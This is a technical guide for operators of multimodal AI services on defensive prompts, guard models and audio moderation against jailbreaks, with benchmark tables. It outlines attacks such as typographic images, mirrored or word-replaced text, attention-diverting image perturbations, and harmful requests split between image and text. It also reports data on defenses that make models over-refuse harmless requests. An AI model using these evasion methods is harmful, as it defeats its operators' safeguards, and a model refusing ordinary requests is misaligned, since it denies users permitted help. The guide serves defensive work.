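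SHIELD's effect varied by model. Across five sets of harmful requests, it lowered the attack success rate from 71% to 52% on LLaVA-1.6 and from 63% to 61% on Qwen2.5-VL, but raised it from 57% to 60% on Qwen2-VL and from 6% to 12% on Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama's rate of clear refusals also rose, from 21% to 52%, because most of its answers without SHIELD were meaningless.

The detailed categories seem to add little. On LLaVA-1.5, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with a short set of general rules and 56% with the complete method. With category rules that didn't specify an action, attacks succeeded 71% of the time, slightly more than the 68% with no defense.

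SHIELD also depends on the VLM following its prompt. When the classifier flags a request to be blocked, the program only prompts the model to refuse, and Qwen2.5-VL still complied with 81% of FigStep requests. Some of these failures may be classification errors. For the rest, having the program return a refusal itself would be more reliable, though the classifier would then be acting as a guard model. Ren and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their results don't show whether SHIELD increases over-refusal.

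| Prompt | Extra work per request | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A few more tokens | One wording has to suit every request, and some models refuse nearly all of them |
| Retrieved | A CLIP embedding and a lookup, after building the pool | An unfamiliar attack matches nothing and gets no prompt |
| Classifier-guided | A classifier call, 1.2 to 2.7 seconds in the SHIELD tests | The classifier picks the wrong category, or the VLM ignores the right instruction |

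A program can also add examples instead of rules. The defense in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) inserts harmless examples when a request looks risky. On Qwen3-VL-2B, it cut the FigStep attack's success rate from 28.0% to 10.5%, a better result than AdaShield's, and lowered a general ability score by only 0.3 points.

### When the picture decides what is safe

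Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested defenses on MSSBench and MOSSBench. MSSBench pairs each question with a safe picture and an unsafe one. For example, practicing a golf swing is harmless on a lawn but risky in an office. MOSSBench contains 300 harmless requests that look alarming. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-32B in ordinary chat. Self-Remind and DPP are two other defensive prompts.

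| Defense | Handled correctly, unsafe picture (%) | Handled correctly, safe picture (%) | Alarming but harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 95 | 24 |
| Self-Remind | 39 | 79 | 22 |
| DPP | 55 | 71 | 37 |
| AdaShield | 32 | 82 | 37 |
| SafeCoDe | 37 | 94 | 6 |

AdaShield gained 19 points on unsafe pictures and lost 14 on safe ones. A model that refused more often regardless of the picture would gain and lose equally, so most of AdaShield's effect came from refusing more often. In tasks that required the model to choose physical actions, AdaShield raised accuracy on unsafe scenes from 11% to 84% but cut it on safe scenes from 94% to 29%. This version of AdaShield chose between strict and relaxed prompts based on estimated risk, so it may differ from the original.

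One likely cause is that the image has too little influence on whether the model refuses. Qwen3-VL-32B's refusal rate on MOSSBench was 24% with the original images and stayed at 24% when blank images replaced them.

SafeCoDe, the paper's own method, works during decoding, the step in which the model chooses each word. It first compares the model's word scores for the real image and a noisy copy, to emphasize words that depend on the picture. A judge model then labels the whole situation safe or unsafe, and SafeCoDe makes refusal words less likely at the start of the answer if the label is safe and more likely if it is unsafe. With Qwen3-VL-32B as its own judge instead of GPT-4o, SafeCoDe still refused only 8% of the harmless requests. However, it needs access to the model's word scores and adds 15 to 24% to the running time.

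AdaShield's low average attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B (4.59% on JailBreakV-28K, mostly against typed jailbreaks) doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. An operator has to test that with harmless requests that look suspicious.

### Conversations of several turns

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains three-turn conversations about everyday pictures. In an escalation, the harmful purpose emerges gradually. A user might ask about hikers near a cliff, then who is closest to the edge, and finally which rock could give way. In a context switch, the user states the harmful purpose first and then asks questions that would be innocent on their own. Each of these conversations has a matching version in which the user wants something harmless, such as advice on safety equipment.

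GPT-5-mini scored caution on the unsafe conversations and helpfulness on the safe ones, both from 1 to 5. A multiple-choice question also tested whether the model recognized the user's purpose. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Defense | Escalation: caution | Escalation: helpfulness | Context switch: caution | Context switch: helpfulness | Context switch: harmful purpose recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
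| None | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 | 76.2 |
| AdaShield | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 3.64 | 51.3 |
| DPP | 3.74 | 3.57 | 4.05 | 3.84 | 54.0 |
| Self-check of the answer | 3.16 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 3.62 | 75.1 |

Both prompts made the model much more cautious while barely reducing its helpfulness, a far better result than on MOSSBench. The safe conversations are probably less alarming than MOSSBench's requests, and a small number of refusals may not show up in an average score. Recognition of harmful purposes fell by more than 20 points. Liu, Kim and colleagues interpret this as the model answering more conservatively rather than understanding better. The prompts may also have led the model to refuse the quiz question, since the correct option describes something harmful.

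When defensive prompts are retrieved or guided by a classifier, the program should check the whole conversation. The last turn of a context switch looks harmless by itself, so AdaShield-A may add no prompt if the program checks only the latest message.

### Where to put the prompt

The AdaShield paper places the defense prompt before the user's request, but the instructions for the model that writes new prompts place it after. *Enhanced MLLM Black-Box Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2025) assumes AdaShield's prompt comes after the request and moves it to the front, on the grounds that models give more weight to earlier text. An operator who copies AdaShield should test both orders.

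The system message, which the operator writes and the user can't edit, is a natural place for a defensive prompt because developers train models to prioritize it. In a long conversation, the system message ends up far from the latest question, so repeating a short version of the prompt beside each new request may help. Three-turn tests are too short to show how quickly the prompt's effect fades.

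### Attacks that anticipate the prompt

MML, the attack from *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (2024), disguises the text in an image by replacing words, mirroring or rotating the image, or encoding the text, and then has the model decode it. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) wrote a long system prompt with this attack in mind. The prompt tells the model to treat instructions in images as coming from the user and to apply the safety rules to the decoded meaning.

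| Attack success rate (%) | Qwen3-VL-4B, no prompt | With prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B, no prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 28.0 | 13.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| MML, replaced words | 29.0 | 27.0 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| MML, mirrored text | 11.2 | 21.6 | 24.3 | 10.6 |

The prompt worked well against plainly readable words but barely affected attacks that used replaced words, and it nearly doubled the success rate of mirrored-text attacks on the smaller model. The rates for mirrored text exclude requests the model failed to decode. All three attack sets contain only harmful requests, so the table doesn't measure over-refusal.

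Sansoterra and colleagues then trained the models to follow the system message when other instructions conflict with it, using simple formatting rules and no safety examples. With the same prompt, the success rate for replaced words fell to 5.4% on the smaller model and 4.4% on the larger one. This suggests that the untrained models often understood the request well enough but didn't apply the instruction, a problem that better wording may not fix.

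MML predates this prompt, so even this test doesn't involve an attacker who adapts to the defense. The AdaShield and SHIELD papers also use existing attack sets. *Seeing No Evil* comes closest to an adaptive test. Its attack optimizes an image to draw the model's attention away from its safety instructions. With a perturbation limit of 32/255, it succeeded on 88% of 50 harmful requests to Qwen-VL. Monitoring the attention for anomalies didn't lower that rate, and correcting the attention lowered it to 26% at the strongest setting but only to 84% at a middle one. An operator who expects such images needs a purifier as well as a defensive prompt.

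An easier option for an attacker who knows about AdaShield-A is to rephrase the typed text until the request no longer resembles anything in the pool. Nobody seems to have measured how often that works.

### Editing a prompt that refuses a medical photograph

Suppose a patient sends a clinic's chatbot a photo of a stitched cut and asks whether some redness around it is normal. The chatbot refuses. Its prompt reads:

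> Examine the image for anything dangerous or disturbing. If you find it, answer "I am sorry". Otherwise, carry out the request.

Under this prompt, the model judges what the picture shows, so a wound counts as disturbing. A better prompt would have the model judge what its answer would help someone do. It would also give the model an alternative to refusing, as in SHIELD's rule for medical advice, which is to recommend a professional and not prescribe treatment.

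> Use the image and text together to work out what the user wants. If an answer would help someone cause harm or break the law, refuse in one sentence. Wounds, blood and medicines are not reasons to refuse. For health questions, describe what is visible, give general information and say when to see a doctor. Otherwise, carry out the request.

To measure the change, the operator runs both prompts on the same requests and has a judge label the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. Partial refusals count as refusals. The test needs harmful requests with medical pictures, such as a photo of a prescription and a question about forging one, because the new exception could let them through. The results might look like this:

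| Requests (hypothetical) | Old prompt | New prompt | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmless medical, refused | 46 | 12 | 37 | 3 |
| 200 other harmless, refused | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 200 general attacks, successful | 10 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 harmful with medical pictures, successful | 4 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

The last two columns count individual requests whose outcome changed. Refusals of harmless medical questions fell from 23% to 6%, and the split of 37 to 3 is far too uneven to be chance. The small changes in the second and third rows could easily be chance. The last row shows a real problem, since a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would occur only about 1% of the time if the edit made no difference.

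The operator should therefore keep the new structure but narrow the exception, for example by adding that it doesn't cover forged prescriptions or requests to hurt someone. The next test needs new pictures and questions, because the operator has fitted the wording to these.

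## Choosing and running a guard model for images

Unlike a defensive prompt, a guard model doesn't depend on the VLM following instructions, because the operator's program does the blocking. Most image guards are themselves VLMs fine-tuned for this one task.

### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a pill bottle and asks how many tablets would be dangerous. The operator's program gives the guard a prompt containing the policy (the list of forbidden categories, usually with short definitions), the photo, the question and, if the VLM has already replied, its answer. The guard then writes a few words, such as "unsafe" and "self-harm".

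To build a guard, developers collect many such prompts with the correct labels and fine-tune a general VLM to produce those labels. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from Gemma 3 4B. Its guard labels the request and the answer separately, which matters because a VLM can give a harmless refusal to a harmful request.

### Turning a word into a score

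The label alone doesn't show how close the decision was. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and higher logits mean more probable tokens. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, ask their guard a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and compare the logits of the two possible answers:

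$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the logits are 1.2 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", the score is 0.69. The program blocks this request at the usual threshold of 0.5 but lets it through at 0.8. The same formula works for a guard that writes "unsafe" or "safe".

To choose a threshold, an operator runs the guard on requests that people have labeled. In this hypothetical example, 100 of the 1,000 requests are harmful.

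| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 900) | Blocks that are correct (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 90 | 51 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 27 | 76 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 65 | 6 | 92 | 76 |

Most guard papers report F1, which is twice the number of correct blocks divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, which few operators would do. A service that sends flagged requests to a slower check might choose a flagging threshold of 0.2, while one that refuses them outright might prefer 0.8.

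F1 also depends on the mix of requests, so F1 figures from different tests can't be compared. With 100 harmless requests instead of 900, the same guard's F1 at a threshold of 0.5 would rise from 80% to 90%. On a test with only harmful requests, a program that flags everything scores 100%.

The score only ranks requests, so a score of 0.69 doesn't mean that 69% of such requests are harmful. The operator has to set the threshold on real traffic, as with CIDER. Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral with prompt instructions that ask for strict, moderate or lenient judgment, so an operator who changes that instruction should measure the threshold again.

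### From Llama Guard 3 Vision to the 2026 models

*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision (2024) as the first guard designed for conversations about images. LlavaGuard (2024) rates images alone and can help clean up image datasets. Google's ShieldGemma 2 (2025) also takes only images, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 (2025) accepts text with several images.

According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, Meta made the 12-billion-parameter guard by removing parts of a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. Meta then trained it on about three text-only examples for every one with images. In Meta's own test of answers to prompts with one image, the guard caught 41% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones.

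Four newer guards appeared in the summer of 2026: Shieldstral, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, SingGuard (Bai, He and colleagues, *SingGuard*, 2026) and SafeAtlas Guard (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *SafeAtlas-VL*, 2026).

| Guard | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard | Ant Group | 2, 4 or 8 | About 2.5 million text and 600,000 multimodal examples | Label and category, with optional reasoning |
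| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 3 | 54.1 million examples, 4.5 million of them multimodal | Score from 0 to 1 for one question |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4 | Human-labeled, public and synthetic examples in 12 languages | Labels for request and answer, with optional categories and reasoning |
| SafeAtlas Guard | Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners | 2, 4 or 8 | 1.5 million examples with 747,000 images | One of five risk levels, and a score from 0 to 100 |

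Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) lists the released model at 3.8 billion parameters and describes it as a public preview that returns a yes or no. An operator who wants to set a threshold should check that the service also returns token probabilities.

Wang and colleagues based SafeAtlas Guard's five levels on disagreement among three older guards, GuardReasoner-VL, Llama Guard 4 and the text-only Qwen3Guard, which they ran on each request and answer. Examples that all three classified as safe went into the lowest level, and those that all three classified as unsafe went into the highest. Among requests that people had labeled, the share that were harmful rose steadily from 2.7% in the lowest level to 96.5% in the highest.

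The program computes a score by averaging the five levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by their probabilities, and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 100. An average level of 3.6, for example, gives a score of 65. Small differences in this score mean little. Human annotators agreed with the order of two examples only 34% of the time when the scores were less than 5 points apart, mostly because they saw no difference, but 97% of the time when the gap was at least 50 points.

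### Which guard does best depends on the test

None of the four papers compares all four of the new guards. Wang and colleagues made the widest comparison, running ten older or rival multimodal guards in their own test setup. The table gives F1 scores for some of them. The scores for answers are averages over two benchmarks, and the last two columns are for images with no conversation.

| Guard | Requests, VLGuard | Answers | Images, HarmImageTest | Images, LlavaGuard test |
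|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, 11B | 35.6 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 63.9 | 51.9 | 26.4 | 18.3 |
| LlavaGuard, 7B | 36.7 | 46.4 | 65.7 | 75.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7B | 89.8 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 67.1 |
| ProGuard, 7B | 77.8 | 72.1 | 69.6 | 70.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5, 4B | 88.2 | 73.9 | 49.5 | 43.0 |
| SafeAtlas Guard, 8B | 94.1 | 77.7 | 68.4 | 71.7 |

SafeAtlas Guard has the highest average over all seven multimodal tasks, at 79.7%. The next best guard, the 3B version of GuardReasoner-VL, averages 75.6%. But Wang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, using validation data where it existed. Guards that return only a label can't be tuned this way, so part of the four-point lead may come from tuning. Larger guards weren't consistently better. The 2B SafeAtlas Guard averaged 79.1%, and the two largest guards did worst.

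The other developers' models also scored highest in the developers' own tests. Calvi and colleagues measured an average of 83.8% for Shieldstral on three image benchmarks, compared with 77.6% for the runner-up, OmniGuard. Bai and colleagues measured 90.9% for the 8B SingGuard on eight multimodal benchmarks, compared with 88.4% for LLaVAShield, an older guard for long conversations.

LLaVAShield's average shows how a guard can raise its benchmark score by flagging too much. It scored over 99% on MM-SafetyBench and VLSBench, which contain only harmful requests. On a third set, by Bai and colleagues, which includes many sensitive but harmless images, it caught 99% of the harmful images but also flagged about 68% of the harmless ones.

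Two papers can use the same benchmark but run different tests. On BeaverTails-V, Wang and colleagues report that GuardReasoner-VL scored 87.5% when it classified requests and 52.5% when it classified answers. Bai and colleagues report 54.2% on the same benchmark, but they gave the guard the whole conversation. Results on VLGuard are more consistent, with three research groups measuring F1 between 64% and 65% for Llama Guard 4.

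### A fixed policy or one supplied at run time

Llama Guard 4 applies 14 hazard categories set by Meta. One covers specialized medical, financial or legal advice, which a clinic's chatbot may have to give. SingGuard, Shieldstral and Nemotron accept a policy in ordinary language with each request, so the clinic could allow general health information but forbid prescriptions.

Bai and colleagues tested whether SingGuard follows a changed policy. They used 2,000 examples in four equal groups and compared the guard with Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model on which SingGuard's largest version is built.

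| Change in the policy | Correct label | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | SingGuard, quick label (%) | SingGuard, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule replaces the one that forbade the content | Unsafe | 52.4 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| New rules don't apply to harmless content | Safe | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| The rule that forbade the content is gone | Safe | 73.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| A new rule forbids content that was allowed | Unsafe | 38.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
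| *Average* | | 64.65 | 71.95 | 74.15 |

SingGuard's average of 74.15% is a clear improvement over the general model, but a guard that labeled everything safe would score 50%. The whole gain comes from flagging more forbidden content, since SingGuard did slightly worse than the general model in both groups where the correct label was "safe". It missed 43% of the content that only a new rule forbade, so an operator who adds a rule should collect examples that break it and count how many the guard catches.

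Much of the remaining evidence on changeable policies comes from text. Singh and colleagues report an average F1 of 85% for Nemotron on two sets of custom policies, compared with 83% for Granite Guardian 3.3. Calvi and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that differ in one narrow respect, such as a threat of physical harm and a kidnapping, and asked about only one of the two. On this test, Shieldstral scored 91.3%, close to the 94.1% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a text-only guard with 20 billion parameters that reasons before it answers.

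After training on public datasets alone, Shieldstral caught only 46% of violations in a validation set that tests narrow distinctions. Adding generated pairs that teach these distinctions to the training data raised that to 95%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 91% to 76%. Calvi and colleagues then merged the two versions with a little of the general model. The merged model caught 86% of violations, and 92% of its flags were correct.

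A new policy can also switch off old protections by accident. According to inclusionAI's *SingGuard* model card, a supplied policy replaces the default categories instead of adding to them. If the clinic supplies only a rule about prescriptions, SingGuard will presumably label a violent image safe. The operator has to copy in every default rule that should still apply. Shieldstral needs a separate run for each narrow question, so ten rules take ten runs unless one broad question can cover them.

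ProGuard handles gaps in the policy differently. During training, Yu and colleagues removed categories at random and rewarded the model for flagging content that fit none of the remaining ones and for generating a name for the missing risk. An operator could use these names to find rules worth adding.

### A quick label or written reasoning first

GuardReasoner-VL and ProGuard write out their reasoning before they give a label. This can help when a rule has exceptions, and it gives a human reviewer something to check, but it makes the guard slower because it has to write many more words.

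SingGuard has three modes, so they can be compared within one model. The quick mode outputs a label and a category. The slow mode outputs a first label, checks the content against each rule, and then gives a final answer that may differ from the first. The hybrid mode stops after the first label if the guard's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise continues as in the slow mode.

| SingGuard mode | Images, F1 (%) | Multimodal, F1 (%) | Changed policies, accuracy (%) | Seconds per example |
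|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 90.6 | 90.2 | 72.0 | 0.43 |
| Hybrid | 91.0 | 90.9 | 73.8 | 0.67 |
| Slow | 91.2 | 91.0 | 74.2 | 7.28 |

The slow mode takes about 17 times as long as the quick one and scores less than one point higher on ordinary tests, though about two points higher on changed policies. The hybrid mode gets most of that gain and, judging by its average time, seems to use reasoning on fewer than one example in ten. It seems the best default if the operator can accept an occasional delay of several seconds.

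Written reasoning doesn't always help. With Nemotron, it raised F1 from 72% to 83% on one custom policy about a game but lowered it from 86% to 73% on another about film. Average F1 over all the policies was 85% with or without it. Without reasoning, Nemotron took 76 milliseconds for a request with an image on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 118 for Llama Guard 4.

An operator who needs a still faster guard can leave out the language model. *VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) joins CLIP's vectors for the text and the image and passes them to a three-layer network, which outputs the probability that the request is malicious. The paper reports that at most about 2% of attacks from unfamiliar datasets got through and at least 96% of harmless prompts passed. However, the harmless training examples came from image-caption datasets, so the network had little chance to learn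 about harmless requests that look alarming. The network also doesn't take a policy as input, so adding a rule would require retraining it.

### Requests, answers or both

Screening the answer takes more computation than screening the request, but it lets the VLM respond safely to a bad request and blocks only harmful answers. In some of Meta's internal tests, screening requests with Llama Guard 4 prevented more violations than screening answers did, but it also led to more refusals. Screening both gives the most protection but requires a second guard call.

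A guard model can do well on requests but badly on answers. Bai and colleagues tested GuardReasoner-VL and the 8B SingGuard on MMDS, a dataset of conversations with images. GuardReasoner-VL's F1 fell from 57% on requests to 23% on answers, while SingGuard's fell from 99% to 90%. Any difference in the share of harmful examples between requests and answers applies to both guards, so it can't explain why GuardReasoner-VL's score fell so much more.

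A guard model that checks answers sometimes needs to see the image as well as the text. For example, "Yes, you can eat those" is harmless on its own but dangerous when the photo shows poisonous mushrooms, and a text-only guard will miss cases like this.

The newest guards take further kinds of input. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), for example, extends the reasoning approach to video and audio.

### Screening generated images

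An image generator takes text from the user and returns an image. The operator can screen the prompt with a text guard, but the image needs its own check, because a harmless prompt sometimes produces a harmful image.

Many guards are poor at judging a picture that comes without a conversation. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Nemotron scored 88% on VLGuard requests but under 50% on both image tests, and Llama Guard 3 Vision detected nothing in either. Bai and colleagues similarly measured an F1 of 0.3% for Llama Guard 3 Vision on pictures of weapons. A guard already in use for a chatbot may therefore not work behind an image generator.

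UnsafeBench is a more direct test for this purpose because it includes AI-generated images. Bai and colleagues found that GuardReasoner-VL scored 84% on it and the three sizes of SingGuard scored between 78% and 80%. In the same tests, ShieldGemma 2 scored 53% and Llama Guard 4 scored 49%. Calvi and colleagues found that Shieldstral scored highest on UnsafeBench, but they didn't test GuardReasoner-VL or SingGuard.

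Training data may explain some of these differences. Wang and colleagues drew on 26.8 million candidate images from seven image generators, as well as web photographs. Nearly all of Nemotron's human-labeled training images are real photographs or text on a plain background. Singh and colleagues chose these because synthetic images in older datasets are often blurry, but they suit user uploads better than generated art. The best test set is a sample of the operator's own generated images, including ones that reviewers have rejected.

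### When image and text are harmful only together

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague's medicine and asks, "How could I swap these without her noticing?" The photo alone is ordinary, and the question alone could be about playing cards, so a guard model has to assess them together to detect the danger.

Bai and colleagues included such pairs in the attack part of SingGuard-Bench, their own benchmark. They split a harmful request between image and text so that each half looked harmless. The attack part seems to include other tricks too, such as harmful words drawn as an image, so the results don't measure performance on split requests alone. The shares of harmless examples flagged can be calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

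| Guard | Attacks caught (%) | Harmless examples flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no guard training | 27 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7B | 37 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 68 | 4 |
| LLaVAShield, 7B | 98 | 38 |
| SingGuard, 2B | 92 | 5 |
| SingGuard, 4B | 67 | 7 |
| SingGuard, 8B | 92 | 6 |

GuardReasoner-VL caught 92% of harmful requests in the ordinary image-and-text part of the same benchmark, so these attacks are much harder for it. SingGuard had two strong results, but its training data includes pairs that the same team made in the same way, an advantage that guards from other developers lack. The 4B version's weak result suggests that this training data isn't enough on its own. The 2B version learned partly by imitating the 8B one, which may be why it did better.

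Training labels can make a guard worse at catching image-text pairs that are harmful only together. For Shieldstral, Calvi and colleagues labeled a pair unsafe if either part was unsafe by itself, so the unsafe examples include no pairs of this kind. SafeAtlas Guard learned from three older guards, one of which never received the image. The other two, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4, missed 63% and 32% of the attacks in the table, so some harmful pairs have probably ended up in SafeAtlas Guard's lowest risk level.

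An operator can build a small test from the service's own images. Each image needs two similarly worded questions, one that is harmful when combined with the image and one that isn't. For the medicine photo, the harmless question could be "How could I sort these so that she notices them?" A guard that flags both questions is reacting to the image, and one that flags neither isn't combining image and text.

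### How errors show up in use

False alarms tend to cluster in one kind of image, which an overall rate can hide. Nemotron flagged 0.1% of harmless school diagrams and 3% of exam questions with images, but 6% of scanned documents. Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.5% of the same documents. Singh and colleagues think documents trigger false alarms because forms and letters resemble private information. Llama Guard 4 might therefore cause fewer complaints for a service that processes invoices, although it catches less harm in most tests. Operators should count blocked photographs, screenshots and documents separately, and have someone review a sample of each.

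Users don't complain about missed harm, so it is much harder to notice. Blocked requests won't reveal it, so the operator also has to review some requests that passed, preferably those that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and a few chosen at random.

Some failures are purely technical. A guard may write something other than "safe" or "unsafe", leave out the category, or name one that isn't in the policy. Operators should expect these errors, according to the SingGuard model card. A program that treats any output without the word "unsafe" as safe will let through requests that received no valid verdict. It should instead retry requests with malformed output or send them to another check. Nemotron accepts only one image at a time, so a program that passes along only the latest image will miss harm in an earlier one.

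When the developer releases a new version of the guard, the old threshold may not suit it. Before switching, the operator should compare both versions on the same labeled requests, as with an edited prompt.

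## Moderating speech, sound and video

Nemotron, SingGuard and Shieldstral accept text and images but not sound. An operator whose service takes voice messages can transcribe each recording and run a text guard on the transcript, run a small classifier on the vectors the multimodal model already computes, or use a guard that accepts audio directly.

### Transcribing the recording first

A guard labels the transcript as it would a typed request, so the operator can use any text guard and policy, and a reviewer can see which words led to a block. But the transcript loses the speaker's identity and tone, as well as every sound that isn't speech. "I know where you live" reads the same whether a friend or a stalker said it, and a gunshot doesn't appear in the transcript.

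*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) adds a second detector to make up for this. One branch transcribes the recording with Whisper, an open speech recognizer, and labels the text with a fine-tuned Gemma 3. The other checks the waveform directly for a child's or public figure's voice, gunfire, screams and sexual sounds. Both give scores from 0 to 1, and the operator writes rules that combine them, such as blocking a recording if the scores for a public figure's voice and for misinformation both pass their thresholds. Because transcripts contain errors, Kang and colleagues trained Gemma partly on sentences they had turned into synthetic speech and transcribed back.

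The table compares AudioGuard with general models prompted to act as judges. An answer counts as correct only if the judge gets both the words and the sound right.

| Judge | Speech, own benchmark (%) | Other sounds, own benchmark (%) | Four outside benchmarks, average (%) | Seconds per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7 | 74.9 | 83.6 | 3.2 |
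| GPT-Audio | 28.9 | 72.0 | 82.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5 | 60.7 | 70.3 | 1.8 |

AudioGuard leads Gemini 3 by more than 47 points on its creators' own speech benchmark but by only 4 on outside benchmarks. Kang and colleagues kept only harmful recordings that ordinary transcript moderation had missed for their benchmark, so it shows what kinds of harm transcripts miss but not how often they miss it in real traffic. Commercial models may also avoid identifying speakers, since OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists speaker identification among the risks the company evaluated.

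The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. On a set of recordings made with a commercial voice generator, AudioGuard scored 89.0% for words and sound together but 79.0% for sound alone, which is impossible if both figures use the same definition. The delays aren't strictly comparable, because AudioGuard ran on a local graphics processor and the commercial judges ran over the internet.

### Classifying the model's internal representations

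A multimodal model that understands a spoken request has to represent its meaning somewhere, probably much as it does for typed text. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) finds the layer where the spoken and typed representations are most alike and trains a small classifier there. The conference version is titled *MULTIGUARD*, which is the more useful name because another group later called an unrelated guard OmniGuard.

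The procedure for speech is as follows:

1. Run 636 recordings and their transcripts through the model. At each layer, average the vectors over all tokens, so that each recording and each transcript has one vector.
2. Score every layer by how much closer a recording is to its own transcript than to other transcripts, and choose the layer with the highest score.
3. Train a network with two hidden layers on vectors from the chosen layer, using requests labeled harmful or harmless.
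4. In use, take the vector from that layer while the model processes a request, and classify it.

The score in step 2 is

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(e_i, a_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(e_i, a_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the vector for transcript $i$ and $a_i$ the vector for its recording. If matching pairs have an average similarity of 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.3, the layer scores 0.5. Subtracting the second average matters because some layers give similar vectors to everything. In LLaMA-Omni 8B, a speech model, the best layer was number 21 of 32.

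The same method works across languages if translations replace the recordings. In Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier at the chosen layer was 82% accurate on languages it wasn't trained on. Accuracy depends heavily on the layer. On four sets of toxic and ordinary text, it was 73% at the chosen layer and 59% at the last one.

For speech, Verma and colleagues trained the classifier on English text examples converted to synthetic speech. Its accuracy averaged 93.1% over nine test sets, but most of these appear to contain only harmful requests, so the average mostly doesn't reflect false alarms. On comments from the Jigsaw dataset, which include harmless ones, accuracy was 82.0%.

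Llama Guard 3 is a better comparison. It classified the requests in six of the nine sets from their written text and averaged 85.4%, while the speech classifier averaged 93.1% on spoken versions of the same requests. The written text amounts to a perfect transcript, so transcribing the speech and passing it to Llama Guard 3 could score at most about 85.4% on these sets.

The classifier adds almost no delay. It took 0.04 seconds to check AdvBench, a set of 520 written requests, compared with 4.85 seconds for the next fastest guard and 87 seconds for Llama Guard 3. These times appear to be totals for the whole set. They exclude the multimodal model's own computation, which the service has to run anyway. Speech should take about as long as text, because the classifier receives a single vector in either case.

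This method needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a hosted model can't use it, and an operator who changes models has to choose a layer and retrain the classifier. If the model can't interpret the input, the classifier probably won't detect the harm. In a test of images containing requests in base64, an encoding that replaces text with scrambled-looking characters, the classifier detected only 0.4%.

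It may also miss what transcription misses, such as tone and background sound. The layer score favors layers where a recording looks most like its transcript, and those layers may represent such features weakly. The tests used synthetic speech with harmful words, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Guards that take the recording itself

In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts text, images, video and audio, on more than 210,000 labeled examples. The resulting guard, which is unrelated to the other guard called OmniGuard, labels content safe or unsafe, lists the categories violated and writes a critique explaining its decision. Other models wrote the critiques used in training. Training with critiques rather than labels alone raised F1 from 63.7% to 65.8% on audio and from 75.7% to 77.2% on text, but writing a critique makes each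 verdict slower.

*GuardReasoner-Omni* trains a guard model on 181,000 examples in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the guard learns to imitate reasoning written by larger models. The researchers then have it answer each training example several times and keep the examples it gets right only some of the time, since it would learn little from the rest. Reinforcement learning on these examples gives half the reward for labeling the request correctly and half for labeling the answer correctly. The guard loses some reward for long reasoning, but only when both labels are correct, so it can still reason at length about hard cases.

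The second stage raised F1 on requests only from 85.4% to 86.4%, but it shortened the average output from 280 tokens to 177. At 100 tokens a second, 177 tokens still take almost two seconds to generate.

| F1 on requests or content (%) | Text | Images | Video | Audio | MuTox (part of audio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard, 7B | 77.2 | 74.9 | 81.4 | 65.8 | 43.7 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7B | 82.0 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 86.0 | 45.4 |

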